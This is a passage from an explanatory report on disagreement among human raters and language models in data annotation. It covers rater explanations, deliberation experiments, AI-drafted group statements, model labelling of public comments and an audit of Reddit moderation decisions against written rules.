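| | Pairs of label and reason | Labels | Labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by the rater who wrote the reason | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three raters | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

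By the researchers' definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Removing them left an average of 1.5 labels per item, rather than the one or so expected if all the extra labels had been errors. The items therefore contained both errors and variation that raters still defended. Raters rejected or doubted 11% of their own pairs, more than the 7% that Chew and colleagues estimated for a typical rater, because the most self-critical raters raise the average.

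The agreement figure of 0.69 is partly a product of the method, because deleting labels that most other raters reject is bound to increase agreement. The figure of 0.50 is better evidence because raters could only remove their own labels. But they had just read everyone else's reasons, and some may have changed their minds about labels that were not mistakes.

The line between error and variation also depends on whose judgement counts. In another item, raters read that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the text gives only a lower limit. One chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. This rater later rejected that reason, but two of the other three accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues class the label as an error, although it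 would have stood if the other raters had decided by majority.

Vote shares are a poor guide to which labels are errors. Each of the 500 items also had 100 votes from ChaosNLI, so the researchers ranked the VariErr labels from the rarest to the most common in those votes. Only 35 of the 100 rarest labels were errors, so discarding all 100 as noise would have removed 65 labels that at least one rater still defended after a month. When the researchers instead ranked the labels by how few of the other VariErr raters accepted the reasons, 47 of the top 100 were errors. These raters had an advantage, though, because they belonged to the same small group whose reconsidered judgements defined an error.

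### Different labels with the same reasoning

To compare thousands of reasons, researchers need to sort them into types. *LiTEx* (2025) provides eight categories for natural language inference. Six rely on the text: who or what a word refers to, sentence structure, word meaning, implied meaning, logical conflict, and information the text doesn't mention. The other two rely on knowledge of the world: plain facts (fire is hot), and social norms and typical causes. Two people who independently sorted 201 explanations agreed closely (kappa = 0.86).

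The study applied the categories to 1,002 items from e-SNLI, a dataset with three explanations for each item's label. On 61% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one category even though they all defended the same label. Marking the relevant words would not have revealed this. For one item, two people marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. These reasons are compatible, so the 61% is not a rate of hidden conflict.

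Hong and colleagues then applied the categories to two datasets in which the labels also vary, VariErr and LiveNLI. LiveNLI has 122 items with at least ten raters each, and the researchers analysed the four raters with the most items in common. The table shows how often two raters' reasons fell into the same category, depending on how the four raters' labels split.

| Split of the four labels | VariErr | LiveNLI |
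|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 76% | 62% |
| 3–1 | 60% | 56% |
| 2–2 | 56% | 60% |
| 2–1–1 | 50% | 54% |

In LiveNLI, raters who all agreed on the label were barely more likely to reason alike than raters who were evenly split. The 2–2 row also shows that many people reason alike and still choose different labels. Four raters form six pairs, and in a 2–2 split two of the pairs share a label and four do not. In VariErr, 56% of the six pairs, or about 3.4 on average, used the same category of reason. At most two of those pairs share a label, so at least 1.4 of the four pairs with different labels, or about a third, also used the same category. In LiveNLI the minimum is 40%. Some of these matches are due to chance, because a few categories are very common. For example, one VariErr rater wrote in 44% of their explanations that something was not mentioned.

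More often, raters agree on a label but give different reasons for it. Hong and colleagues found, after correcting for chance, that raters who gave the same type of reason usually agreed on the label, while raters who agreed on the label often gave different types of reason. A developer who keeps only the labels is therefore more likely to miss different reasons among raters who agree than similar reasons among raters who disagree.

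Raters also differed in the kind of reason they preferred. In LiveNLI, one rater appealed to norms or typical causes in 54% of explanations and another in 16%, on largely the same items. This looks like a difference in standards, and an instruction about how much outside knowledge to use might reduce it.

### Combining marked words without a majority vote

Some projects ask raters to mark the words that led to their decision, which is quicker than writing a sentence. The usual way to combine the marks is majority vote, which keeps a word only if more than half of the raters marked it. Muscato and colleagues, whose hate speech models with soft scores were discussed earlier, compared this with two alternatives. A union keeps every word that any rater marked, and a soft rationale scores each word by the share of raters who marked it.

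One example is a post attacking people who support immigration. Two raters called it hate speech and the third called it offensive, a milder category.

| Words | Who marked them | Majority | Union | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | All three | Kept | Kept | 1.00 |
| illegal | Both "hate speech" raters | Kept | Kept | 0.67 |
| liberal | One "hate speech" rater and the "offensive" rater | Kept | Kept | 0.67 |
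| culture, refugees, idiot | Only the "offensive" rater | Dropped | Kept | 0.33 |

The majority vote removes exactly the words that only the dissenter marked. One of them, "idiot", is a plain insult, which may be why this rater saw the post as abuse and not as hatred of a group. The union keeps the word, but it would also keep every word in the post if a careless rater highlighted all of it. The soft version shows that one rater in three marked "idiot", but not that this rater also chose the milder label. To preserve that link, a dataset has to store each rater's marks with that rater's label and combine marks across raters only when an analysis requires it.

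Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions generally produce better models and explanations, but their evidence is mixed. In one family of models, training on soft marks and labels raised the overlap with people's marked words on the English posts (from 0.65 to 0.68) but lowered it on the Portuguese comments (from 0.75 to 0.66). They found no significant difference between the majority and soft versions on the English data. A better reason to keep minority marks is the one Plank gave for labels, that they can't be recovered once only the aggregate is kept.

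### Learning each rater's way of explaining

If raters have stable ways of explaining themselves, a model might learn to predict what a particular rater would write about a new item. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, first tested whether such habits exist among the four VariErr raters. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two explanations of the same item naturally resemble each other, so the researchers subtracted the part that came from the item:

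v = r − (r · x) x

Here r represents the label and explanation, x represents the item (both scaled to length 1), and v is what remains. From a single v, a classifier picked the right rater out of four 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the average v from 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A single explanation is mostly about its item, so a rater's habits become clear only across many explanations.

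One rater wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most words such as "might" and the most first-person phrases. These habits may have little to do with judgement. A classifier that used only such surface features identified the rater half the time, so a recognisable style is weak evidence that a rater applies a distinctive standard.

Chen and colleagues then trained models to imitate each rater. They showed the model two human responses that gave the same item the same label, and rewarded it for preferring the target rater's. They treated the other response as valid but less typical of that rater. These imitations were easier to recognise as the target rater's than those from ordinary training. Prompting a model with examples of the rater's work was less reliable than either training method.

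Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, also generated explanations for each VariErr rater. They report that modelling explanations raised the F1 score of predicted labels from 70.5 to 93.9 out of 100. The cause is unclear, because training the explanation model does not update the label classifier in either of their two designs. The lower figure also comes from earlier work, so other differences between the studies may account for the gain.

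### Whether raters invent their reasons afterwards

The main objection to collecting reasons is that raters may decide by instinct and then invent a reason that sounds good. This clearly applies to e-SNLI, whose writers were given a label and had to justify it. Raters in VariErr and LiveNLI explained their own labels as they gave them, and Chew and colleagues regard such explanations as a record of reasoning at the time rather than a later rationalisation. This is an improvement because nobody has to guess at another person's reasons or reconstruct their own from memory. But a rater can still choose a label by instinct and then look for an argument to support it.

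The second round of VariErr is only weak evidence that raters' written reasons caused their labels. Raters rejected or doubted 11% of their own reasons, which suggests they weren't simply defending whatever they had written. They accepted the other 89%, which shows that most of the reasons are coherent, but a plausible reason invented after the fact would also seem sensible a month later. Stable habits of explanation don't settle the matter either, since people may rationalise consistently. In Riedler and colleagues' study, the raters who kept their labels but changed their explanations could also have been rationalising, although they had seen new evidence.

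A stronger test would change the detail a rater cites and ask for a new judgement. If a rater calls a comment toxic because of one word, the tester can replace that word and see whether the judgement changes. None of these datasets includes such a test, so it remains unknown how often raters' stated reasons drive their labels.

How serious this objection is depends on how the reasons are used. A moderator may think of a reason for removing a post only after deciding to remove it, and the reason may still be good. Anyone can check whether the post contains the threat the moderator cites and whether the rule covers it. The objection is more serious for developers who train a model on written reasons, hoping to teach it how people decide.

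### Why extracted reasons are no substitute

Software can also pick out the parts of a text that most influenced a model's prediction. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two such methods on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The usual automatic checks ask how far the passages account for the model's confidence p in its prediction:

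sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(passages alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the passages))

If the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on the passages alone and 0.30 without them, sufficiency is 0.90 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. With both scores adjusted against a blank text, the better method scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for a baseline that rated words at random.

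A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to reach it. The passages from the better-scoring method failed both tests in seven cases, and those from the other method failed both in nine. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. A second expert had selected passages by hand, choosing whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them that told the story of each case in order. These selections were shorter than those of the better-scoring method (3,959 word pieces against 5,183), and the first expert found them far more sufficient.

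The study used ten cases and one judging expert, so it can't give a precise failure rate. The second expert also knew that the Court had found a violation, so these passages, too, justify a known outcome. But the study shows that a passage can strongly affect a model's prediction without giving a person any reason to accept it. The extraction methods identify text that influenced the model, but that text can be a fragment of a date, which doesn't show what rule supports the prediction.

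### Summaries, cost and privacy

A team with hundreds of reasons will want to summarise them, but a summary can lose minority reasons as easily as a majority vote does. Three of the four VariErr raters wrote that the item about hunches doesn't specify whether the hunches were realistic. The fourth pointed out that the author provides potential evidence for them. A one-sentence summary would probably report only the first point. Grouping reasons by label is also risky. In the opening example, it would put raters 2 and 3 together and hide how close rater 2 was to rater 1.

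A safer summary lists every distinct reason, with the number of people who gave it and a link to what they wrote. Teams should be careful about having a model sort the reasons. The best classifier in the *LiTEx* study put 70% of explanations in the right category, but its average F1 score across the eight categories was only 58 out of 100. This average weights rare and common categories equally, so the gap suggests that the classifier did worse on the rare ones, where minority reasons are most likely to be. Newer models may do better, but a person should still check reasons that appear only once or twice.

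Collecting reasons is slow. Each VariErr rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Across all raters, that came to 164 hours for 500 items, or about 20 minutes per item. Expert time costs more, and Namazov and colleagues report that their study of ten cases cost thousands of euros. A team could save money by asking for reasons only on disputed items. But it learns which items are disputed only after people have voted, and the original raters would then have to explain their votes from memory. The team could instead send the disputed items to new raters and ask for a label and a reason at the same time.

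Written reasons also make raters easier to identify. Chen and colleagues' study had a 96% success rate in identifying authors, so removing names does little to protect raters who have written many explanations, at least when someone has other samples of their writing and only a few candidates. The rate would be much lower with thousands of possible authors.

Background details add to the risk. Sarumi and colleagues print the age, gender, nationality and education of each VariErr rater. Three of the four are master's students, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues state that the raters were students plus their paper's first author, so a reader can work out which labels are the first author's. Being identified does little harm when the task is about newspaper prices, but it could be dangerous for someone who rates political or religious content. Teams can publish broad categories instead of exact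 details, restrict access to the full text of sensitive reasons, and tell raters beforehand who will see what they write.

### A dissent record for one item

In an invented example, a user tells a medical chatbot that their baby has a temperature of 38.2°C and asks what to give her. The chatbot suggests a common fever medicine and advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. Five clinicians judge whether the reply meets the criterion "tells the user when to seek care". Four say it does, and one disagrees.

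| Field | Entry | What it later makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Not met (the other four said "met") | Counting the dissent in the label distribution and finding similar splits |
| Reason | The reply doesn't ask how old the baby is. Under three months, a fever this high needs urgent assessment, so waiting three days could be dangerous. | Checking the argument on its merits, and telling a substantive objection from a slip |
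| Evidence relied on | The user's word "baby", with no age given; the reply's advice to wait three days | Checking whether the other four noticed the same words |
| Relevant background | Works in children's emergency medicine | Seeing whether specialists share the concern, and whether the panel has enough of them |
| Guideline version | 1.3, which does not mention missing information | Finding every judgement to review when the rule changes |
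| Date | 12 May 2026 | Separating a change of mind from a change in medical advice, and timing a retest |
| What would change the rater's mind | The user says that the baby is over three months old, or the reply gives separate advice for younger babies | Testing whether the stated reason drives the judgement |

The team should also store a code for each rater, so that it can contact the same person again without publishing a name. The background entry includes only details relevant to the judgement. A reader needs to know that the dissenter treats sick children, but not the dissenter's age or nationality.

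The record lets the criterion's owner see that the minority may have noticed a danger the majority missed. The owner could then ask a specialist to check the medical claim and, if it is correct, require in version 1.4 that replies ask for a missing age when the advice depends on it. A search for judgements made under version 1.3 would find the other items that need rechecking.

The team can also use the last field to test the objection about invented reasons. They can change the user's message so that the baby is eight months old, keep the chatbot's reply the same, and send the item back to the dissenter. If the judgement changes to "met", the missing age probably mattered. If the dissenter still says "not met", the stated reason was incomplete, and the team can ask what else is wrong with the reply.

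## Experiments in which raters see each other's reasons

The four clinicians in the fever example who accepted the chatbot's reply never saw their colleague's objection. If they had read it, some might have realised that they had overlooked the baby's age, and others might have had a good answer to it. But raters who change their judgement after seeing other people's may just be giving in to the majority, and the final votes look the same either way. To tell persuasion from conformity, researchers need to know what raters thought beforehand and how they would have answered a second time without seeing other people's judgements.

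### Arguments about questions with a right answer

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Official guidelines settle the answer but are easy to misapply. For example, a position in national government counts as evidence that someone lives in the country, but a position in city government doesn't count as evidence that they live in the city. The researchers paired workers who disagreed and had them argue in a chat window, where they could cite five short rules by name. Workers in a comparison group read one written argument for the opposite answer and could then reconsider but not reply.

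Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and reading a single written argument raised it by 6.8. The experiment was small, with 38 workers in the discussion group, 12 in the comparison group and 23 hard questions. Each discussion took about 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering.

In a second experiment, 12 workers had to solve word puzzles by picking the one word on a list that fitted some clues and avoided others. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, but there was no comparison group. The researchers had checked beforehand that each puzzle had one best answer. The result shows that people readily recognise a correct answer when someone explains it, but this helps less when a question has several defensible answers.

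*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the arguments or the votes cause the improvement. In the experiment, 316 crowd workers first labelled texts alone and then joined groups of three that each contained one dissenter. After two rounds of discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or answered "irresolvable". Another 26 workers saw how others had voted but could not discuss the case, and 24 only answered again.

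On 25 sentences with a known answer, workers who had discussed the case were more accurate than all the others. Workers who saw only the votes did not detectably improve on the original answers, but these control groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The accuracy score also excluded "irresolvable" answers, which may overstate the discussion group's accuracy if workers chose that option for cases they would otherwise have got wrong. Still, the comparison is good evidence that reading and answering arguments improves accuracy more than learning that most others disagree.

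### Disagreements that survive discussion

The workers in Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues' study also discussed whether product reviews were sarcastic, a question with no official answer. These groups were no less likely to reach agreement than the groups judging where people had lived. But groups agreed less often when their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. When every member blamed taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. Workers named the cause after the discussion, however, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

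Some groups also agreed on a wrong answer. Among groups that agreed about where someone had lived, those that blamed missing context were more likely to be right, and those that thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to be wrong. This makes sense because members can point out when the text doesn't support an assumption, but they can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

Experts with long guidelines also leave many disputes unsettled. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues studied 36 sleep technologists, who classify recordings of brain waves and other signals into stages of sleep. Each of 12 three-person panels received a recording of one patient's night of sleep, cut into 30-second segments. The experts first classified every segment alone, then took turns reviewing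 the disputed ones, where they saw their colleagues' current votes and earlier reasons under pseudonyms. For each decision in this review, they had to cite at least one of 36 guideline rules and state how far the recording met that rule's conditions.

| | Segments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 10,349 | 100% |
| Disputed at first | 4,543 | 44% of all segments |
| Resolved within three rounds | 2,876 | 63% of disputed segments |
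| Still disputed | 1,667 | 37% of disputed segments |

The share of segments on which all three experts agreed rose from 56% to 84%. The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was that only some of the experts cited a particular feature of the recording, especially slow brain waves. The method itself creates part of this link, because experts who end up choosing different stages have to cite different rules, and those rules mention different features. Even so, the cited features show what needs clarifying. A panel split over slow waves needs a clearer test for them, and a general reminder to follow the guidelines would not help.

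Disputes also lasted longer when experts had viewed the signals through different frequency filters. In an early face-to-face session, changing the display settings resolved some cases without further argument. Those experts had in effect been looking at different evidence. The researchers suggest letting each expert view the data with a colleague's settings.

The study measured agreement and had no independent set of correct answers to compare it with. It also had no group of experts who reviewed their answers without seeing reasons, so the 63% includes corrected slips and deference as well as persuasion. Adjudication significantly lowered the share of sleep classified as REM (rapid eye movement), a figure doctors use in diagnosis, but nobody knows whether the lower share was more accurate. The experts trusted the adjudicated record more than their own first version.

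One way to test an adjudicated answer is to have a second person adjudicate the same case. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on errors in chatbots' medical answers, notes that projects usually adjudicate each case once and treat the result as final. Some of its cases went to two adjudicators, because medical experts can disagree during adjudication too.

### Agreement without persuasion

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues looked for conformity in the 136 groups that began split two to one. In about half of them, everyone ended up accepting the original majority's answer. The researchers conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because the other outcomes combined were just as common. But those outcomes include groups that never agreed, so the test does not show that a lone dissenter won as often as the majority did. The researchers had also promised a bonus for each case in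 which every member gave the correct answer, which gave dissenters a financial reason to agree with the majority.

A group can also converge on something its members don't much like. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents into groups of 24 to play a description game. In each of 40 rounds, the players were paired at random and each described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Consensus strength is the average similarity of all the players' final descriptions, as measured by a language model.

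| AI agents in the group of 24 | Consensus strength |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group converged slightly more strongly than people did alone, and the agents tended to adapt to the people. With eight or twelve, people adapted to the agents' language more than the agents adapted to theirs, but the group converged less. With 18, consensus was strong again, but on a different kind of description. The group with three agents described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares. People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description, even though they had helped produce it.

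Questionnaires suggest why they went along with it. People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI wrote it, but more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was saying. When most of the group consists of agents that talk alike, the second tendency makes people more willing to adopt the agents' descriptions.

The reported player numbers imply that each condition had only one group, so some of the differences may be peculiar to those groups. The results also depend on the model. When the researchers replaced the eight agents with a weaker model from the same family, consensus strength was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The game also rewarded players for matching each other, whereas a rater is supposed to judge the item. The lesson for rating panels is therefore narrow. Similarity between people's answers is a poor measure of whether they endorse the result,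 so a panel should ask about endorsement separately.

An AI system that sees a panel's votes doesn't necessarily follow them. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, showed GPT-5.4 the ratings of physicians who had disagreed. The model changed its label in 70 of 217 cases. In the 165 cases where one answer had the most votes, it chose a different answer 77 times. *AcuityBench* takes this as a sign that the model responds to the source of the disagreement. But these cases have no agreed answer, so the departures from the most common answer could also be arbitrary.

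### AI-drafted group statements

AI can also mediate between people. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and used those predictions to select one. Members then criticised the statement in writing, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

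Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and many moved closer to one another's views during the process. The researchers also compared the meaning of the texts numerically and found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while still respecting the majority's position.

Letting critics respond to a draft before it becomes final treats a minority better than simply outvoting it. But textual similarity cannot show whether a revision addressed an objection. If a critic says that a policy would ruin small farms, adding "while recognising the concerns of farmers" brings the statement closer to the critic's text without changing the policy. The critic has to say whether the revision addresses the objection. The organisers should also keep the original opinions and critiques with the statement.

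### Four models and 1,260 public comments

US agencies must invite public comments on many of the rules they propose, and some now use language models to sort the comments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients.

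The researchers used five wordings to ask four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and what its main argument was. On 150 comments the researchers had labelled themselves, each model's average accuracy on support or opposition was between 93% and 96%. An agency that checked only this accuracy would conclude that the models were interchangeable.

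The models produced very different themes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each produced more than 230 distinct themes on average, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of themes that appeared on both by the number that appeared on either. The overlap averaged 0.13 between lists from the same model given differently worded requests, and 0.03 between lists from different models. This measure exaggerates the disagreement because it counts "food access" and "healthy food access" as different themes, so the researchers also grouped themes with similar meanings before comparing the models comment by comment.

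They then gave the models a list of 17 categories, which experts had developed in an earlier study of the same comments.

| Result for a comment | Models wrote their own themes | Models chose from the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| All four models gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

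Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the deeper disagreement without resolving it. The list added no information about the comments and only reduced the number of answers available to the models. Even with the list, the models assigned different themes to 61% of the comments, and their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini.

A short list of categories can hide a commenter's specific complaint. A convenience store worker wrote that having to display a fixed number of units of each product would make perishable food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "inventory waste". A category such as "economic impact" would cover both. An official who saw only that category would know that a shop objected to the cost, but might miss the complaint about spoilage, which the agency could address by changing the display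 requirement.

This argument is limited because grouping themes by meaning only partly corrects for differences in wording, so the 78% probably still includes models that made the same point in different words. Merging those themes removes no real disagreement. A fixed list can also be the right tool if the agency only needs to count the comments that mention cost. Someone has to read a sample of the merged comments to find out whether the list removed differences in wording or in argument.

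### Revising labels after seeing other people's

Najera and colleagues then selected 40 comments, ten from each of the four rows of the table. The four models and one human annotator each gave every comment a label and a supporting quotation, without seeing one another's work. In the second round, each model saw all four models' labels and could revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds, with a quotation for each idea.

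| | Kept own theme | Moved to another labeller's theme | Gave a new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Seeing other labels sometimes led to new themes rather than agreement. The annotator had first summarised one comment as saying that the proposal would improve the health of less affluent people. Because of a quotation that a model had picked out, the annotator decided this was too narrow and changed the label to refer to the health of the whole population, a theme that none of the models had given. On another comment, the number of distinct themes rose from two to four after the exchange.

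Najera and colleagues emphasise that the annotator often introduced themes absent from the models' work. The annotator did so on nine comments, but Llama introduced new themes on 12, so the table does not show that this ability is distinctively human. The annotator also had more material than the models did.

The study's main limit is that it had only one annotator. Another person might have kept nearly every label or copied the models' far more often. The annotator also didn't relabel any comments without seeing the models' labels. People in Abercrombie and colleagues' study changed about a quarter of their answers with no prompting, so some of this annotator's 21 revisions may have had nothing to do with the models. The sorting into kept, moved and new also depends on how similar two labels must be to count as one theme, and the researchers had no principled way to set that threshold. They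 note that the counts show how labellers revised, but not whether the revisions were improvements.

### A two-round procedure

These experiments support having raters judge alone first and exchange reasons afterwards.

In the first round, each rater gives a judgement and a reason, and the team locks both. The label distribution should come from this round, because the votes stop being independent once raters have seen one another's votes. A panel may vote 5–0 after a discussion because one rater's good argument persuaded the other four.

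In the second round, raters read and answer the reasons, then judge again in private. Pseudonyms help, because discussion in Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues' early meetings tended to favour the most dominant experts and those who seemed most qualified. Raters should be free to answer that a case cannot be resolved, and their pay should not depend on agreeing. Showing the reasons without the vote count also seems sensible, since votes alone brought no detectable gain in accuracy and may add pressure, but none of these studies tested this arrangement.

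The team should store both rounds and the discussion between them, and ask everyone who changed their answer why. Suppose the dissenter's reason in the fever example persuades three of the other four clinicians, who had overlooked the baby's age. The vote goes from 4–1 for "met" to 4–1 for "not met". A team that kept only the second vote would not know that a clinician working alone will usually miss the problem. The team can also use the discussion for training. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care workers understood the reasons for a diagnosis better when they saw their own mistakes together with specialists' discussions.

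The team can estimate how much of the change is conformity by running the second round in three versions. In an invented example, 25% of dissenters change their answer when they judge the item again with no new information, 35% when they also see the votes, and 60% when they see the votes and the reasons. If the team assigned the versions at random, ordinary inconsistency accounts for 25 percentage points of the change, the votes for 10 and the reasons for 25.

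The team should then label each remaining disagreement by its cause, because different causes need different remedies. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) likewise uses separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement, including deliberation.

| What raters still disagree about | Cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the item doesn't supply | Missing information | Get the fact, or record that nobody can tell |
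| Whether the item contains a certain feature | Different readings of the evidence | Have raters mark the evidence and compare how they viewed it |
| What the rule covers | Unclear rule | Ask the owner of the rule to decide and revise the wording |
| Which consideration matters more | Differing values | Report the split, or have an accountable person decide |

In the fever example, the last clinician might still vote "met" because the reply does say when to seek care, even if its advice is unsafe for a young baby. That is a dispute about what the criterion covers, so it should go to the criterion's owner. Another round of discussion would waste time.

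A second label can record how much the disagreement matters. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests an AI system on the records of patients with a blood cancer. A senior haematologist settled disagreements between annotators. The study's categories separated slips that would not alter a clinical decision from conclusions that would lead to different treatment. The evaluation dropped questions that the haematologist could not answer either. Teams that drop questions should report how many, since removing the hardest ones makes a system look better than it is.

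Assigning a cause is itself a judgement, and the two specialists in Abercrombie and colleagues' study often disagreed about which cause applied. Two people should therefore assign the cause independently, using the raters' own explanations, and keep both labels if they differ.

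## An audit of moderation decisions under written rules

When raters disagree about what a written rule covers, someone can check each decision against the rule's text instead of counting votes. The text may support two opposite decisions, or it may not support the one that most raters preferred.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why even careful rules leave some cases open. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles or a child's toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. Hart thought that officials have to make a choice in doubtful cases because logic alone can't settle them.

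*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) applied this idea to Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of communities under Reddit's rules and each community's own. Both researchers work for Reddit. They audited more than 193,000 decisions by a language model to approve or remove content. The audit was retrospective and none of the decisions took effect, so the study can't show how the method would perform in live moderation.

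### How the audit works

The auditor is a language model that receives the content, the rules, a record of the community's past decisions and the decision under review. It judges how well the rules support the decision, rather than deciding the case afresh. The examples below are all invented removals under the r/AskReddit rule headed "No questions seeking professional advice".

| Level | Meaning | Question that the model removed |
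|---|---|---|
| Clearly defensible | A rule directly authorises the decision | "My landlord kept my deposit. Can I sue?" |
| Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support the decision | "What should people ask a lawyer before renting a flat?" |
| Indefensible | No rule authorises the decision, or the reasoning relies on ideas that are not in the rules | "What's the best advice a teacher gave you?" |

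The auditor has to answer in a fixed order. It sets out its reasoning, cites a rule, and rates how much weight past decisions carry. It then does the inverse check, considering whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and finally chooses a level. O'Herlihy and Català wanted it to commit to a rule before giving a verdict. This helps, but a model may still lean towards a verdict early and cite whichever rule supports it.

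Two indices summarise the results:

Defensibility Index = clearly or plausibly defensible decisions / all audited decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions for which the inverse check says "yes" / all audited decisions

The Defensibility Index is a form of set-valued scoring, because "approve" and "remove" can both count as correct for the same comment.

### Matching the moderators and following the rules

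The main results come from a random sample of decisions in 398 communities and a "balanced" sample with more contested cases. A missed removal is content that moderators removed but the model approved.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Audited decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' labels | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
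| Missed removals judged defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Decisions that matched the moderators' but were judged indefensible | About 6% | 5.8% |

O'Herlihy and Català conclude that conventional tests penalise a model for decisions the rules allow. Their headline figure is the gap of 46.6 percentage points between F1 and the Defensibility Index in the random sample. But these two scores measure such different things that the gap means little. For removals, F1 is

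F1 = 2 × shared removals / (2 × shared removals + missed removals + extra removals)

This formula ignores every comment that the model and the moderators both approved. Suppose the model and the moderators each remove 80 of 1,000 comments, but only 37 of the comments they remove are the same. F1 is 74 / (74 + 43 + 43), or 46%, even though the model and the moderators agree on 914 comments.

The Defensibility Index does give credit for approvals, so the fair comparison is with plain agreement. O'Herlihy and Català don't report that agreement rate, but they count 6,760 disagreements in the balanced sample, which implies agreement of 66% and a gap of about 21 points instead of 33. For the random sample, their other figures imply agreement of very roughly 90%, which would leave almost no gap.

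The auditor defended 79.8% of the missed removals, which is better evidence that moderators' labels are an incomplete standard. But where rules only list what is forbidden, approving a comment is defensible unless the comment clearly breaks one of them. A system that approved everything might therefore get a high Defensibility Index, and the paper reports no score for such a system as a comparison. The auditor did distinguish between decisions to some extent, since it rejected about 20% of the missed removals but only 7.7% of all decisions.

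In the balanced sample, the auditor defended the model in 5,449 of the 6,760 disagreements. O'Herlihy and Català say that in some of these the rules permit both decisions, and that in others the model followed the text while the moderator applied an unwritten norm. They don't say how many are of each kind. The difference matters because a community can leave an ambiguous rule to its moderators' judgement, but it may want to write down a norm they are already enforcing.

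### One forum's rules at three levels of detail

r/AskReddit publishes its rules as headings, as headings with short descriptions, and as full text with exceptions and worked examples. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions against each version.

| Version of the rules | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
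| With short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Most of the fall in ambiguity came from adding the short descriptions. The effect was largest for removals, because a moderator needs a specific rule to justify a removal. The auditor found 48.5% of removals clearly defensible with headings alone and 74.6% with more detail, so the extra text mostly made plausible justifications clear.

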